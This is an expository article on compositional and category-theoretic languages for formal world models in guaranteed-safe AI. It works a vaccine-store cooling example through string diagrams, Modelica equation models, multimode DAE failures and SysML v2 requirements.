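# Compositional and Category-Theoretic Languages for Formal World Models

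## What a formal world model is and what it takes to build one from parts

A formal world model is a mathematical description of a system and its surroundings, precise enough that people or programs can prove claims about it. Modellers build models of systems such as power grids and hospitals from components. Each component is a submodel with a declared interface, which consists of the variables or ports through which it and other components affect each other. A compositional modelling language is a notation for describing and joining components, with rules that determine what the combined model means. Simulation engineers, systems engineers and computer scientists have each designed such languages for their own purposes. Researchers in category theory, a branch of mathematics concerned with how things combine, have proposed languages meant to cover all of these uses.

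Part of the recent interest comes from AI safety researchers who want proofs about AI systems rather than tests alone. A proof about a system's effects requires a model of the world in which those effects occur.

### The world model as one part of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) sets out a framework with three parts. The world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects the world outside it. The specification states precisely which behaviours are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence, called a certificate, that the system meets the specification in that model. A small trusted program can check the certificate. The guarantee holds only relative to the model. If the model leaves out a failure that can happen, the system can still do harm even though the certificate is valid.

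The checking program is small because it is the software everyone has to trust. A search program or another AI may look for the certificate by any method, however opaque, because a bad certificate fails the check. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), relies on the same separation between search and checking.

A formal world model is built to support proofs. A learned neural world model, the subject of Yu's *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), is a network trained to predict what follows from an action, and accurate prediction alone does not establish safety. The two kinds of model can overlap. Dalrymple and colleagues put a learned black-box simulator at Level 1 of their scale of world models, and *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive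 model and build a symbolic abstraction of it for verification.

### A vaccine store

A refrigerated store for vaccines is small enough to work through in full. (Vaccine supply chains are also on Ammann's list of systems worth modelling.) The store must stay at or below 8 °C, and the air outside is at 25 °C. Write T for the temperature inside, in °C, and measure time in hours. Then

dT/dt = 0.1(25 − T) − 3u,

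where u is 1 when the cooling runs and 0 in a power cut. The term 0.1(25 − T) is heat leaking in, faster the colder the store is. At 5 °C the leak alone would warm the store by 2 degrees per hour, and the cooling removes 3, so with the power on the temperature falls by 1 degree per hour.

Now suppose the power fails when the store is at 5 °C. With u = 0, let D = 25 − T be the gap between outside and inside. The equation becomes dD/dt = −0.1D, so the gap shrinks exponentially from its starting value of 20, and

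T(t) = 25 − 20e^(−0.1t).

The store reaches 8 °C when the gap is 17, so e^(−0.1t) = 17/20 = 0.85 and t = −10 ln 0.85 ≈ 1.63 hours, or about 98 minutes. Any longer cut breaches the specification.

A certificate for this system can be cruder than the exact solution. The temperature only rises during the cut, so it never drops below 5 °C and the leak never exceeds 2 degrees per hour. Therefore T(t) ≤ 5 + 2t, and a cut of up to 1.5 hours is safe. A program needs little more than arithmetic to check this argument. However, the argument does not establish whether cuts between 1.5 and 1.63 hours are safe, although the shorter of these are harmless.

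The store also shows how a sound proof can mislead. The proof about 1.5-hour cuts is valid, but it assumes that the air around the store is 25 °C. On a 35 °C day, the gap starts at 30 and the store reaches its limit when the gap is 27, after 10 ln(30/27) ≈ 1.05 hours.

### Syntax, semantics and joining

The single equation above combines several parts: a mains supply, a cooling unit, an insulated room and perhaps an alarm. To write them separately and join them, a modeller needs a language with two layers. The syntax determines which expressions or diagrams are legal. The semantics assigns each legal expression a mathematical object, such as a function, a set of possible trajectories or a probability distribution.

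A semantics is compositional when one can compute the meaning of the whole from the meanings of the parts and the way they are joined. Piedeleu and Zanasi (2023), in *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists*, illustrate this with a toy programming language in which "p ; p′" is the program that runs p and then p′. Writing ⟦p⟧ for the meaning of p, the rule is

⟦p ; p′⟧ = ⟦p′⟧ ∘ ⟦p⟧,

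where ∘ means "apply the right-hand function first". Joining two programs corresponds exactly to joining their meanings, and nothing else about the programs' text matters.

The practical benefit is a method of proof called induction on the syntax. If every basic piece has a property, and every way of joining pieces preserves it, then everything built in the language has it, however large. As Piedeleu and Zanasi point out, many scientific diagrams, such as circuits and Bayesian networks, traditionally come without a formal account of how to take them apart and put them back together, so this method does not apply to them.

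Running components in sequence is also only one way to join them. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for research proposals, specifies three, all of which the vaccine store needs. One component's output may set another's input, as the cooling unit sets u. Two systems may sit side by side and have to agree where they touch. For example, the store and the building around it share a wall, and the heat that leaves one enters the other. A system may also switch between regimes, here "power on" and "power cut", each with its own equation.

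### Four things "machine-checkable" can mean

People who propose modelling languages often describe them as machine-checkable. The word covers at least four different checks.

| What holds | What a program does | In the vaccine store |
|---|---|---|
| The model is well formed | Compares the text or diagram with the grammar | Brackets balance and every symbol has a declaration |
| Interfaces and units match | Compares the two sides of each connection | A thermometer reporting in °C feeds an alarm that expects °C |
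| The model runs in simulation | Computes one trajectory from chosen starting values | A two-hour cut starting at 5 °C ends at about 8.6 °C |
| A property has a proof | Checks a certificate covering every case in the model | No cut of 1.5 hours or less, starting at 5 °C, breaches 8 °C |

ARIA distinguishes two of these by name, asking for both type-checking (which covers matching interfaces) and proof-checking. Type-checking can miss serious mistakes. If an engineer types +3u instead of −3u, the model is still well-formed, has consistent units and runs normally, but the "cooling" heats the store. To find the mistake, someone has to look at the trajectory or try to prove the 8 °C limit and fail.

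The four also don't form a sequence in which each step requires the one before. Suppose the model allows a power cut of any length up to 1.5 hours and gives no probabilities. A simulator can't run it until somebody picks a length, and the run then tests only that length. A proof can cover every length at once. Conversely, many models run well in simulation without anyone ever proving anything about them.

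### The minimum of category theory

A category consists of objects, morphisms and a rule of composition. A morphism f: X → Y goes from object X to object Y, and composing it with g: Y → Z gives f ; g: X → Z, read "f, then g". Every object has an identity morphism, and composing another morphism with it leaves that morphism unchanged. Composition must also be associative, which Fong and Spivak explain in *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (2018) as the requirement that combining a chain of chains gives the same result as combining the one long chain. Sets and functions form a category. For the vaccine store, the objects are kinds of signal (a temperature over time, an on/off state over time) and the morphisms are components that turn one signal into another.

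A monoidal category adds a parallel product, written ⊗. The object X ⊗ Y is X and Y side by side, and f ⊗ g is f acting on X while g acts independently on Y. If wires may also cross, the category is symmetric monoidal.

A string diagram is a picture of boxes joined by wires that denotes exactly one morphism in a monoidal category. Boxes stand for morphisms and wires for objects. Peter Selinger's survey, *A survey of graphical languages for monoidal categories* (2009), traces such notation in physics back to Roger Penrose. Here is the store with its cooling unit and an alarm:

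```
                               ┌───────┐
outside air ───────────────────┤       │        ┌───────┐
              ┌──────┐         │ store ├── T ───┤ alarm ├── a
mains ────────┤ unit ├── u ────┤       │        └───────┘
              └──────┘         └───────┘
```

The diagram runs from left to right, though some authors draw theirs from bottom to top. The cooling unit turns the state of the mains into u. The store, whose starting temperature is fixed inside the box, takes the outside temperature and u as inputs and produces T. The alarm turns T into an on/off signal a. In symbols, the diagram is (id ⊗ unit) ; store ; alarm, where id is the bare wire that carries the outside temperature past the cooling unit.

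Piedeleu and Zanasi give the rule of thumb that "only the connectivity matters". A reader may stretch wires, slide boxes along them and let wires cross, and the diagram still denotes the same morphism. The order in which wires enter a box does count, so swapping the two inputs of the store gives a different diagram. Drawing also makes some algebra unnecessary. As *String Diagrams for Quantum Foundations, Computing and Natural Language Processing* (2026) notes, the interchange law

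(f ⊗ g) ; (h ⊗ i) = (f ; h) ⊗ (g ; i)

needs no separate statement in pictures. Two vaccine stores side by side, each with its own unit, look the same whether one groups the boxes by column or by row.

Diagrams can also distinguish computations that a formula writes the same way. The formula f(g(x), g(x), y), another example from Piedeleu and Zanasi, can be drawn as two different diagrams. One copies x and applies g to each copy. The other applies g once and copies the result, which saves work if g is hard to compute. If g is a noisy thermometer, the two diagrams can give different results, because separate readings may differ while copies of one reading are identical. Markov categories, whose morphisms behave like random processes and whose wires allow copying and discarding, make that difference precise.

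Even a controller as simple as a thermostat needs more than this minimum, because a wire must run from T back to the cooling unit, and the basic rules forbid bending a wire backwards. Loops require a richer kind of category, such as the traced monoidal categories that Piedeleu and Zanasi also cover.

The last notion is the functor, a map from one category to another that preserves identities and composition, so F(f ; g) = F(f) ; F(g). A monoidal functor also preserves the parallel product, so F(f ⊗ g) = F(f) ⊗ F(g), with the product on the right taken in the second category. These equations generalize the earlier rule for compositional semantics. The first category holds the diagrams, the second holds the meanings, and the functor is the semantics. A modeller only has to give a meaning to each basic wire and box and make sure that these meanings satisfy any equations the language imposes,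 because they then determine the meaning of every larger diagram.

The same drawing can describe different kinds of model, depending on the choice of the second category. With sets and functions, the store box means the function that solves the differential equation for given inputs. With relations, a box means a set of permitted input–output pairs, and two boxes in sequence permit a pair whenever both permit some shared value on the middle wire. Unlike a function with one output, a relation can express "a cut of any length up to 1.5 hours".

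### The approaches and what divides them

Equation-based languages such as Modelica give each physical component its own equations and connect components at ports, and a tool then simulates the whole. SysML v2, a language for systems engineering, puts a system's parts, connections and requirements into one description that different tools can read. In probabilistic programming, the model is a program that makes random choices, and an inference algorithm computes how likely the outcomes are. Markov categories provide an algebra of string diagrams for the same kind of randomness. Other category theorists want a single framework in which differential equations, automata and random processes all join by the same rules. Contracts pair what a component assumes about its environment with what it guarantees in return, so engineers can reason about a large system without examining the internals of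 every part. ARIA's programme aims to find one common language that can express many of the others. A sceptical option is to keep the existing theorem provers and model checkers and design no new language.

Three questions divide these approaches, and the most important is whether building a model from parts makes it easier to verify. Piedeleu and Zanasi hold that compositionality is what makes formal reasoning feasible at large scale. Fong and Spivak open their book with a reason for caution. In their example, one network on the points A, B and C links only A and B, and another links only B and C. A is not connected to C in either network, but it is when the two are combined. Knowing only that A and C are unconnected in each network isn't enough to predict this, because it leaves out how each network links to B. Fong and Spivak call such surprises generative effects. Similarly, two vaccine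 stores that each pass a test on the same backup generator may fail together if it cannot power both, and a verifier that kept only the two test results would miss this.

The approaches also differ on whether one language can express both chance and ignorance. If the manager of the store has good records of how long power cuts last, the manager can calculate the probability of a cut longer than 1.63 hours. But if the grid changed last year, the manager may not know which distribution now applies and may have no probabilities to assign to the candidates. This is usually called Knightian uncertainty. ARIA wants world models that combine the two, and it is not obvious that the rules for joining components still hold when they are combined.

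The remaining question is whether these languages help the people who use them. For a single store, an engineer can find the 1.63 hours on paper with a differential equation, so the case for a new language has to come from people who have tried it on systems too large or too mixed to solve that way.

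## Equation-based component languages: the case from Modelica

Modelica is a language in which engineers describe physical systems by writing equations for each component. The case for building formal world models on it is practical, because Modelica has had thirty years of development and has a free specification, a standard library of components and several competing tools. Its models also reduce to differential equations like the one for the vaccine store, and a proof about a physical system would start from such equations.

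### From a boiler to a common language

Hilding Elmqvist had the idea for an equation-based modeling language in 1976, as a doctoral student at Lund in Sweden. Engineers who wanted to simulate a plant had to rearrange its equations by hand until each one computed one unknown. History slides from the Modelica Association (2019) list this kind of manual work, followed by the question of whether a tool could do all of it. *A Structured Model Language for Large Continuous Systems* (Elmqvist, 1978) presented the resulting language, Dymola, which took objects from the programming language Simula and equation-sorting methods from graph theory. The test case, a boiler with 250 equations, took eight pages of code.

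Few people took it up. *Origins of Equation-based Modeling* (LCCC, 2012), a set of slides from a workshop at Lund, sums up the thesis as "Great ideas but premature", and according to LTH, Lund's engineering faculty, it was more or less forgotten for years. Elmqvist resumed the work in 1991. By then other groups were designing similar languages, and in October 1996 an international group set out to unify them so that engineers could exchange models and libraries. The group finished Modelica 1.0 in September 1997. According to the Modelica Association, the group began with continuous time because the existing languages already used differential-algebraic equations (DAEs) as a common mathematical framework there. A DAE system combines equations for rates of change with algebraic equations that must hold at every instant.

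The association published the current version, 3.7, on 19 May 2026. The language's designers intend it for models with more than a hundred thousand equations.

### Components without fixed inputs and outputs

A wall lets heat through in proportion to the temperature difference between its two sides, whichever quantities the surroundings fix. This law has no set direction from input to output, unlike the wires in the diagram of the vaccine store. Modelica components state such laws as equations and leave open which variable each equation will compute, an approach Modelica users call acausal modelling. Peter Fritzson says its main benefit is reuse, since the same component fits wherever its law applies.

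Components meet at connectors, which carry potential variables and flow variables. The online textbook Modelica by Example also calls potential variables "across" variables. A flow variable measures how much of something enters the component. For electricity the pair is voltage and current, and for heat it is temperature and heat flow. When a modeller connects several ports, the tool generates equations that make the potentials equal and the flows sum to zero. The flow equation expresses conservation. For example, a thermal connection stores no heat, so any heat that leaves one component enters another.

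The following listing builds the vaccine store this way. It counts time in hours, where Modelica's convention is seconds, and heat in kilojoules.

```
connector HeatPort
  Real T;              // temperature, °C
  flow Real Q;         // heat entering the component, kJ per hour
end HeatPort;

model ThermalMass      // anything that warms up as heat enters
  parameter Real C = 100;      // kJ per °C
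  HeatPort p;
equation
  C*der(p.T) = p.Q;
end ThermalMass;

model Wall
  parameter Real G = 10;       // kJ per hour per °C
  HeatPort a, b;
equation
  a.Q = G*(a.T - b.T);
  a.Q + b.Q = 0;
end Wall;

model Outside
  parameter Real T0 = 25;
  HeatPort p;
equation
  p.T = T0;
end Outside;

model Cooler
  parameter Real u = 0;        // 1 = running, 0 = power cut
  HeatPort p;
equation
  p.Q = 300*u;
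end Cooler;

model VaccineStore
  Outside outside;
  Wall wall;
  ThermalMass store(p(T(start = 5, fixed = true)));
  Cooler cooler;
equation
  connect(outside.p, wall.a);
  connect(wall.b, store.p);
  connect(cooler.p, store.p);
end VaccineStore;
```

The tool first flattens the model, which means that it replaces the hierarchy of components by one list of equations:

```
outside.p.T = 25
wall.a.Q = 10*(wall.a.T - wall.b.T)
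wall.a.Q + wall.b.Q = 0
100*der(store.p.T) = store.p.Q
cooler.p.Q = 300*u

outside.p.T = wall.a.T                       // outside meets wall
outside.p.Q + wall.a.Q = 0

wall.b.T = store.p.T                         // wall, store and cooler meet
cooler.p.T = store.p.T
wall.b.Q + store.p.Q + cooler.p.Q = 0
```

The first five equations come from the components and the other five from the connections. If T is the store's temperature, substituting gives 100 dT/dt = 10(25 − T) − 300u. Dividing by 100 recovers the original equation, dT/dt = 0.1(25 − T) − 3u.

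Nobody had to derive that equation. If the store turns out to share a wall with a heated office, the modeller adds a second Wall and connects it. This adds a term to the last equation in the list and leaves the existing components unchanged. ARIA asks for this way of joining systems that touch in its call.

Models like this one have a simple compositional semantics in which the meaning of a component is the set of all trajectories that satisfy its equations. The meaning of the whole model is the set of all trajectories that satisfy every component's equations and the connection equations.

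### Counting equations and unknowns

A system with fewer equations than unknowns doesn't have a unique solution, and in a model with thousands of equations the missing one is hard to find. Since version 3.0, Modelica has required each component to be balanced, which means it must have as many equations as unknowns, counting one extra equation for each flow variable at its ports. ThermalMass has two unknowns, T and Q, and one equation of its own, and the flow variable Q adds the second. Wall has four unknowns, two equations of its own and two more from its flow variables. If an engineer forgets the line a.Q + b.Q = 0, the tool can report the fault in Wall before anyone uses it in a larger model.

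Connections supply the missing equations, one for each flow variable. Joining n heat ports produces n − 1 equations between temperatures and one for the sum of the flows, which makes n in total. An unconnected port gets the single equation Q = 0. Any model assembled from balanced components, however large, therefore has as many equations as unknowns. This is an example of induction on the syntax, in a language that engineers already use. It depends on each connector having equal numbers of potentials and flows. Coic's *What's inside a connector?* warns that an unbalanced connector leaves the whole system with too many or too few equations.

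However, matching counts do not guarantee a solution. Take two copies of Outside, one at 25 °C and one at 20 °C, and connect them directly. Each is balanced, and together they have four unknowns and four equations:

T₁ = 25, T₂ = 20, T₁ = T₂, Q₁ + Q₂ = 0.

The first three contradict each other. If both copies are at 25 °C, the contradiction disappears, but the equations don't determine how much heat flows from one to the other.

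Tools catch this example with a second check, on the flattened model, in which they try to pair each equation with a different unknown that occurs in it. Here Q₁ and Q₂ both occur only in the last equation, so no complete pairing exists. *Structural Analysis of Multimode DAE Systems* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Malandain, 2021) describes such structural analysis as much less computationally demanding than testing the equations numerically, since it uses only which variables occur in which equations. But it can miss failures that depend on the particular numbers in the equations. For example, x + y = 1 and x + y = 2 pass because tools can pair the first with x and the second with y, but the equations have no solution.

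The Modelica Association's *Modelica® Language Specification* (2026) warns that a model can meet all the language's conditions and still fail to initialize or run.

### Reducing the index

Balanced equations may also need work before a solver can use them. Suppose a steel shelf in the store is in such close contact with the air that the two always have the same temperature. The modeller adds another ThermalMass with C = 50 and connects it to the store. If H is the net heat entering from the wall and the cooler, the equations are

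100 dT₁/dt = Q₁, 50 dT₂/dt = Q₂, T₁ = T₂, Q₁ + Q₂ = H.

At each instant the solver has the temperatures and must compute the two rates of change and the two heat flows. Only three of the equations contain any of these four unknowns. The equation T₁ = T₂ contains none.

But if the temperatures are always equal, their rates of change are equal too. Differentiating the third equation gives dT₁/dt = dT₂/dt, which makes four equations for the four unknowns. The solution is dT/dt = H/150, as expected for a single body with the combined heat capacity. Benveniste and colleagues call the added equation latent, because the original equations already implied it. A model's index is the number of rounds of differentiation it needs, and index reduction is the automatic search for the equations to differentiate. According to the Modelica Association, many models in the standard library can't reasonably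 be simulated without index reduction.

A strong argument for acausal languages is that one person can model the shelf and another the air without knowing about each other, and the tool works out the consequences of combining the two models.

### When the equations change during a run

The tools handle the power cut easily because only the value of u changes and the same variables remain unknown. Other changes replace one set of equations with another. Engineers call such systems multimode, and a clutch is a standard example. Two shafts turn at speeds ω₁ and ω₂ under torques τ₁ and τ₂. While the clutch is released, both torques are zero. While it is engaged, ω₁ = ω₂ because the shafts must turn together, and τ₁ + τ₂ = 0. The engaged mode needs one round of differentiation, as the shelf did, and the released mode needs none.

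Benveniste, Caillaud and Malandain (2020), in *The Mathematical Foundations of Physical Systems Modeling Languages*, wrote this clutch in Modelica, with initial speeds of 1 and 1.5 and engagement at 5 seconds. They tested it in the open-source OpenModelica and in Dymola, now a commercial Modelica tool. Both accepted the model as structurally sound, then stopped with a division by zero when the clutch engaged. The tools had analysed the structure once, as if it were the same in both modes, and had produced a torque formula that divides by 1 when the clutch is released and by 0 when it is engaged.

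The researchers also tried Mathematica, which is not a Modelica tool but has a toolbox for such systems. It finished the run but gave a wrong answer, in which angular momentum was not conserved and a small change in the speeds before engagement led to completely different speeds afterwards. For a safety argument this is worse than a crash, because the engineer gets no warning. The researchers think that Mathematica treated the change of mode as a new initialization, for which any common speed would satisfy ω₁ = ω₂.

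It is hard to call these failures departures from the standard, because the specification does not define how to simulate a model. It consists largely of prose rules for translating a model into flat equations, and requires only that the result satisfy those equations "as well as possible". The problem is also mathematical. *Structural Methods for handling mode changes in multimode DAE systems* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2025) reports that there is no general definition of a solution of a multimode DAE system, only definitions for particular areas such as contact mechanics. Sets of trajectories therefore cannot, in general, supply the semantics of these systems. One can always combine the equations of two multimode components, but the meaning of the combination when the mode changes may be undefined.

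### Computing the restart

For the clutch, the 2020 report derives the missing speed. Write the dynamics over a very short time step ∂, where aᵢ stands for friction, bᵢ is the inverse of the shaft's moment of inertia, and τ₂ = −τ₁ = −τ:

ω₁⁺ = ω₁⁻ + ∂(a₁ + b₁τ)

ω₂⁺ = ω₂⁻ + ∂(a₂ − b₂τ)

The minus and plus signs mark the speeds before and after engagement. At the instant of contact the rule ω₁ = ω₂ conflicts with the speeds the shafts already have. Benveniste and colleagues resolve the conflict by a principle of causality: the new mode can't undo what the previous instant has fixed. They drop the rule for that one instant and require ω₁⁺ = ω₂⁺ one step later. As ∂ shrinks to zero the torque grows without limit, so setting ∂ = 0 at once would lose its effect. They first eliminate τ, by multiplying the first equation by b₂ and the second by b₁ and adding. Letting ∂ go to zero then gives

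ω⁺ = (b₂ω₁⁻ + b₁ω₂⁻) / (b₁ + b₂),

an average of the two speeds that gives more weight to the heavier shaft. In the Dymola run the shafts had reached 0.951 and 1.454 when the program stopped. Their moments of inertia were 1 and 2, so b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0.5, and both should have continued at about 1.286. Angular momentum is the same before and after.

The 2025 report replaces this hand elimination with a general algorithm. Its test case, on which major tools still crashed, is a ball on a rope. The ball flies freely until the rope pulls taut, when the tension becomes infinite. The algorithm therefore works with the tension multiplied by the time step, which stays finite. The resulting equations conserve the ball's angular momentum, even though the model doesn't include that law explicitly.

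The method requires the variables that become infinite to enter the equations linearly, and it handles only changes between modes that each last for some time. A ball that bounces back elastically spends no time in the taut-rope mode, so that case remains future work. The method also treats one mode change at a time, while the number of modes typically grows exponentially with the number of subsystems.

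To get a working model today, engineers often smooth the switch, so that a valve or clutch takes a short time to close. Benveniste and colleagues object that the smoothing has to fit the time scales of the whole system, so a component tuned for one machine may not suit another. In *Algorithms for the Structural Analysis of Multimode Modelica Models*, Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2022) instead analyse all the modes together and rewrite the model into a form that existing tools compile correctly. Their method is still structural, so it can't rule out numerical singularities.

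A related project keeps more of the component structure. Current tools flatten a model before reducing its index, so a thousand copies of the same radiator become a thousand separate groups of equations. Caillaud, Benveniste and Malandain (2025), in *Benchmarking the Modular Structural Analysis Algorithm*, analyse each class of component once and attach a summary called a structural interface. They report that the analysis scaled almost logarithmically on a model of an urban heating network. The method works best when a model has few classes and the connections between them are close to tree-shaped. It reduces the work of compiling a model but does not prove the model safe.

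### Exchanging compiled components

A supplier may be willing to share a working model of a refrigerator but not its equations. The Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI), an open standard, lets the supplier export the model as a single file, called a Functional Mock-up Unit (FMU). The file describes the variables and usually contains compiled code. In "model exchange", the receiving tool's solver integrates the model. In "co-simulation", each FMU includes its own solver, and a coordinating program passes values between the FMUs at set times.

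An FMU has fixed inputs and outputs, so it can't be connected acausally to other components. Suppose the store and the steel shelf are two FMUs that each take a heat flow as input and give a temperature as output. The two temperatures must be equal, but neither FMU can take the other's temperature as an input. Index reduction solved this problem by working on the equations, which FMUs don't expose.

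Co-simulation adds an error of its own, because each unit uses old inputs between exchanges. Suppose the store and the wall are separate units that exchange values every two hours, and a power cut starts when the store is at 5 °C. The wall computes a leak of 200 kJ per hour, and the store uses this value for the full two hours and reaches 9.0 °C. The exact answer is 8.6 °C, since the leak weakens as the store warms. Exchanging every half hour gives 8.7 °C. The error here is on the safe side, but with the cooling running, the simulated store comes out colder than it should.

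Events between exchanges also cause problems. The store passes 8 °C after 1.63 hours, but an alarm in a third unit could not respond until the two-hour exchange. Coordinating programs can return to an earlier time or let a unit stop its step early. The Modelica Association's programme for its 2025 conference includes a comparison of these two remedies with a third that predicts the event, so researchers were still studying the question.

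### Modelica and its successors in 2025 and 2026

Modelica's libraries are in better condition than the clutch example might suggest. In May 2025, OpenModelica (2025) tested a beta version of the Modelica Standard Library, and 531 of 534 test models compiled to FMUs. This is evidence only about compilation, because the test log records no successful simulations. The likely cause is a fault in the test set-up, since the log also shows an error in loading the settings of the program that runs the FMUs.

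Modelica still has no direct way to write partial differential equations, which describe quantities that vary across space. To model the warm corner near the store's door, a modeller has to divide the room into small volumes and connect them.

Newer languages keep the equation-based design but change the software around it. Dyad, from the company JuliaHub, builds on ModelingToolkit, a modelling library for the Julia programming language. Such systems also have to simplify large sets of equations, and much of that work comes from connections, which produce many trivial equalities. In a forum thread, *How to improve structural_simplify performance?*, a ModelingToolkit user reports that simplification is slow on larger systems and spends much of its time removing these equalities. One user's report is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the reasons Caillaud and colleagues give for analysing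 components before flattening them.

### What a safety proof would still need

All these tools are built for simulation, which requires a definite value for every parameter. If the manager knows only that the outside air will be between 25 and 35 °C, someone must still choose one value of T0. A modeller can declare a minimum and a maximum for a variable, but the tool uses these limits to check a run, not to explore the values between them. An engineer can prove that every temperature in the range gives a safe time between the 1.63 and 1.05 hours at the extremes, because warmer air outside can only heat the store faster, but Modelica has no notation for that proof.

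In their research on mode changes, Benveniste and colleagues likewise require the restart after a change to be unique, and their algorithm reports an underspecified change to the user as a fault in the model. That is right for a simulator, but someone who doesn't know whether an impact will be elastic, and wants a guarantee that holds either way, needs a model that keeps both outcomes.

Modelica also lacks rules for deriving a property of the whole from properties of the parts, except for the balance rule, which covers only numbers of equations. If the wall never lets in more than 200 kJ per hour and the store warms by at most 1 degree for every 100 kJ, then a 1.5-hour cut warms the store by at most 3 degrees, and a store that starts at 5 °C stays within its limit of 8 °C. Modelica has no rule for drawing this conclusion. An engineer can write the limit into the model as an assertion, but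 the tool checks it only along the trajectory it is computing.

Finally, a simulation produces a table of numbers rather than a certificate, so relying on it means trusting the flattening, the index reduction and the numerical solver. One possible solution is to pass the flat equations to a theorem prover for hybrid systems, which combine continuous change with sudden switches. This would work well for the vaccine store because its ten equations reduce to the one that gave the bound T(t) ≤ 5 + 2t. The prover's small checker could confirm the bound, but confirming that the ten equations correctly represent the connected components would require a formal version of the flattening rules. A model containing the clutch would also need an agreed definition of its solutions before anyone could prove anything about them.

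## System description languages: the case from SysML v2

The Modelica version of the vaccine store includes the outside air temperature and the rate at which heat leaks in, but it doesn't record the 8 °C limit or which part is supposed to keep the store below it. Systems engineers record that information in the Systems Modeling Language (SysML), a standard from an industry consortium called the Object Management Group (OMG). The argument for basing formal world models on SysML is that a proof needs precise requirements as well as equations, and many engineering organisations already keep their requirements in SysML.

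A SysML model describes a system's requirements, its structure (parts and the connections between them) and its behaviour (states, actions and the signals that trigger them). OMG (2025) also lists analysis cases and verification cases, which describe the calculations and checks that engineers run on the system. Links join these elements. For example, an allocation can assign the function "keep the vaccines cold" to the cooling unit. If a manufacturer lowers the temperature limit to 7 °C, an engineer can follow the links from the requirement to every part and test that depends on it.

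### The criticisms of version 1

OMG released SysML 1.0 in September 2007 as an extension of the Unified Modeling Language (UML), which software engineers use to diagram software. *Part I. A Quick Tour of Systems Modeling with SysML v2*, an online textbook page from sim4edu, traces the main weakness of version 1 to this choice, because UML has no precise semantics for its behaviour diagrams. For example, if a power cut and a door-open signal reach a controller together, the outcome may depend on which the controller handles first, and UML does not specify the order. Researchers have given UML state machines many different formal semantics, so a proof about a diagram holds only under the semantics it assumes.

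Molnár, Graics and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Formal Verification of SysML v2 Models*, add that tools exchanged models poorly and that different diagrams of the same information did not fit together well. Requirements in version 1 were ordinary prose with links to other elements. A program could find the sentence "the store shall stay at or below 8 °C" and the part it belonged to, but could not evaluate the sentence. Engineers could write the requirement as a formula in a separate element, called a constraint block, but then had to keep the sentence and the formula consistent.

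### The 2025 standard

Work on a replacement began in December 2017, according to OMG's *SST AIAA Award*, and OMG approved a beta version in July 2023. OMG adopted the final specifications on 30 June 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms's copy of the project's readme. OMG announced the adoption on 21 July and published the formal versions in September.

OMG's *Object Management Group Approves Final Adoption of the SysML V2 Specification* (2025) covers three documents. SysML 2.0 defines the language for systems engineers, with textual and graphical notations for the same model. The Systems Modeling API and Services specification defines a standard interface that lets other programs read, search and change a model. The Kernel Modeling Language (KerML) replaces UML as the foundation of SysML and supplies its basic concepts and their semantics.

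### The vaccine store as a SysML model

In text, the store, its parts and its temperature requirement look like this:

```
package VaccineStoreModel {
  private import ScalarValues::*;

  item def PowerLost;
  item def PowerBack;
  port def MainsPort {
    in item lost : PowerLost;
    in item back : PowerBack;
  }
  port def TemperaturePort {
    out attribute celsius : Real;
  }

  part def CoolingUnit {
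    port mains : MainsPort;
    exhibit state modes {
      entry; then cooling;
      state cooling;
      state stopped;
      transition first cooling
        accept lost : PowerLost via mains then stopped;
      transition first stopped
        accept back : PowerBack via mains then cooling;
    }
  }
  part def Thermometer { port reading : TemperaturePort; }
  part def Alarm { port input : ~TemperaturePort; }

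  part def VaccineStore {
    attribute temperature : Real;    // °C
    attribute outside : Real;        // °C
    part unit : CoolingUnit;
    part thermometer : Thermometer;
    part alarm : Alarm;
    connect thermometer.reading to alarm.input;
  }

  requirement def StaysCold {
    doc /* The store shall stay at or below 8 °C. */
    subject s : VaccineStore;
    assume constraint { s.outside <= 25.0 }
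    require constraint { s.temperature <= 8.0 }
  }

  part depot : VaccineStore;
  action keepCold;
  allocate keepCold to depot.unit;
  satisfy requirement limit : StaysCold by depot;
}
```

The keyword "part def" defines a kind of part, and "part" alone introduces a particular use of one. The tilde reverses the direction of a port, so the alarm receives what the thermometer sends.

The requirement has a precise logical form. As *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) explains, the standard treats it as an implication: if all the assumptions are true, all the required constraints must be true. Here that is

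outside ≤ 25 → temperature ≤ 8.

On a 35 °C day the left side is false, so the formula is true even if the store reaches 12 °C. The earlier proof about the store had the same weakness, but here the weather assumption appears next to the limit, where a reviewer can object to it.

The formula does not include a time, but an engineer means that the store must never exceed 8 °C. Expressing this requires a temporal logic operator such as "always". Molnár and colleagues reported in 2024 that neither KerML nor SysML v2 supported temporal logic. A working group at OMG was preparing a library for it.

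The listing also omits the heat equation. Engineers can keep it in a simulation language such as Modelica and link it to the SysML model. OMG has had a standard for translating between SysML and Modelica since 2012, long before version 2.

### Which mistakes a tool can find

| Mistake in the store model | What can find it |
|---|---|
| The requirement refers to "s.temprature" | A SysML editor, since no such name exists |
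| The alarm has TemperaturePort as its type | A SysML editor, since a part can't be a kind of port |
| Another requirement sets a minimum of 9 °C | A solver, since no temperature meets both limits |
| Nobody wrote the transition from "stopped" to "cooling" | A model checker, since the unit never restarts |
| A two-hour power cut warms the store to 8.6 °C | A simulation or proof that includes the heat equation |

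Automated modelling tools can now rely on the checks in the top two rows. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement*, LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues (2026) use a language model to draft SysML from a written description. A conformance checker lists the errors, and the language model revises the draft until none remain, which ensures only that the text is legal SysML. They tested this method on 151 descriptions with four language models.

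The last statement in the listing, "satisfy", asserts that the depot meets the requirement, but an editor accepts the assertion without testing it. A correct translation into logic has to make the assertion the goal of the proof. If the translation included it among the facts about the depot, the prover could derive the 8 °C limit by assuming it.

For the third row, an engineer needs a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of formulas. Molnár and colleagues demonstrate one, SysMD, on a water tank. The tank's length and width are each between 1.0 and 1.1 m, its height is between 0.1 and 1 m, and its volume must be between 1,000 and 2,000 litres. SysMD narrowed the height to between 0.826 and 1 m, because even a tank with the largest allowed base needs a height of 1/(1.1 × 1.1) ≈ 0.826 m to hold 1,000 litres (1 m³).

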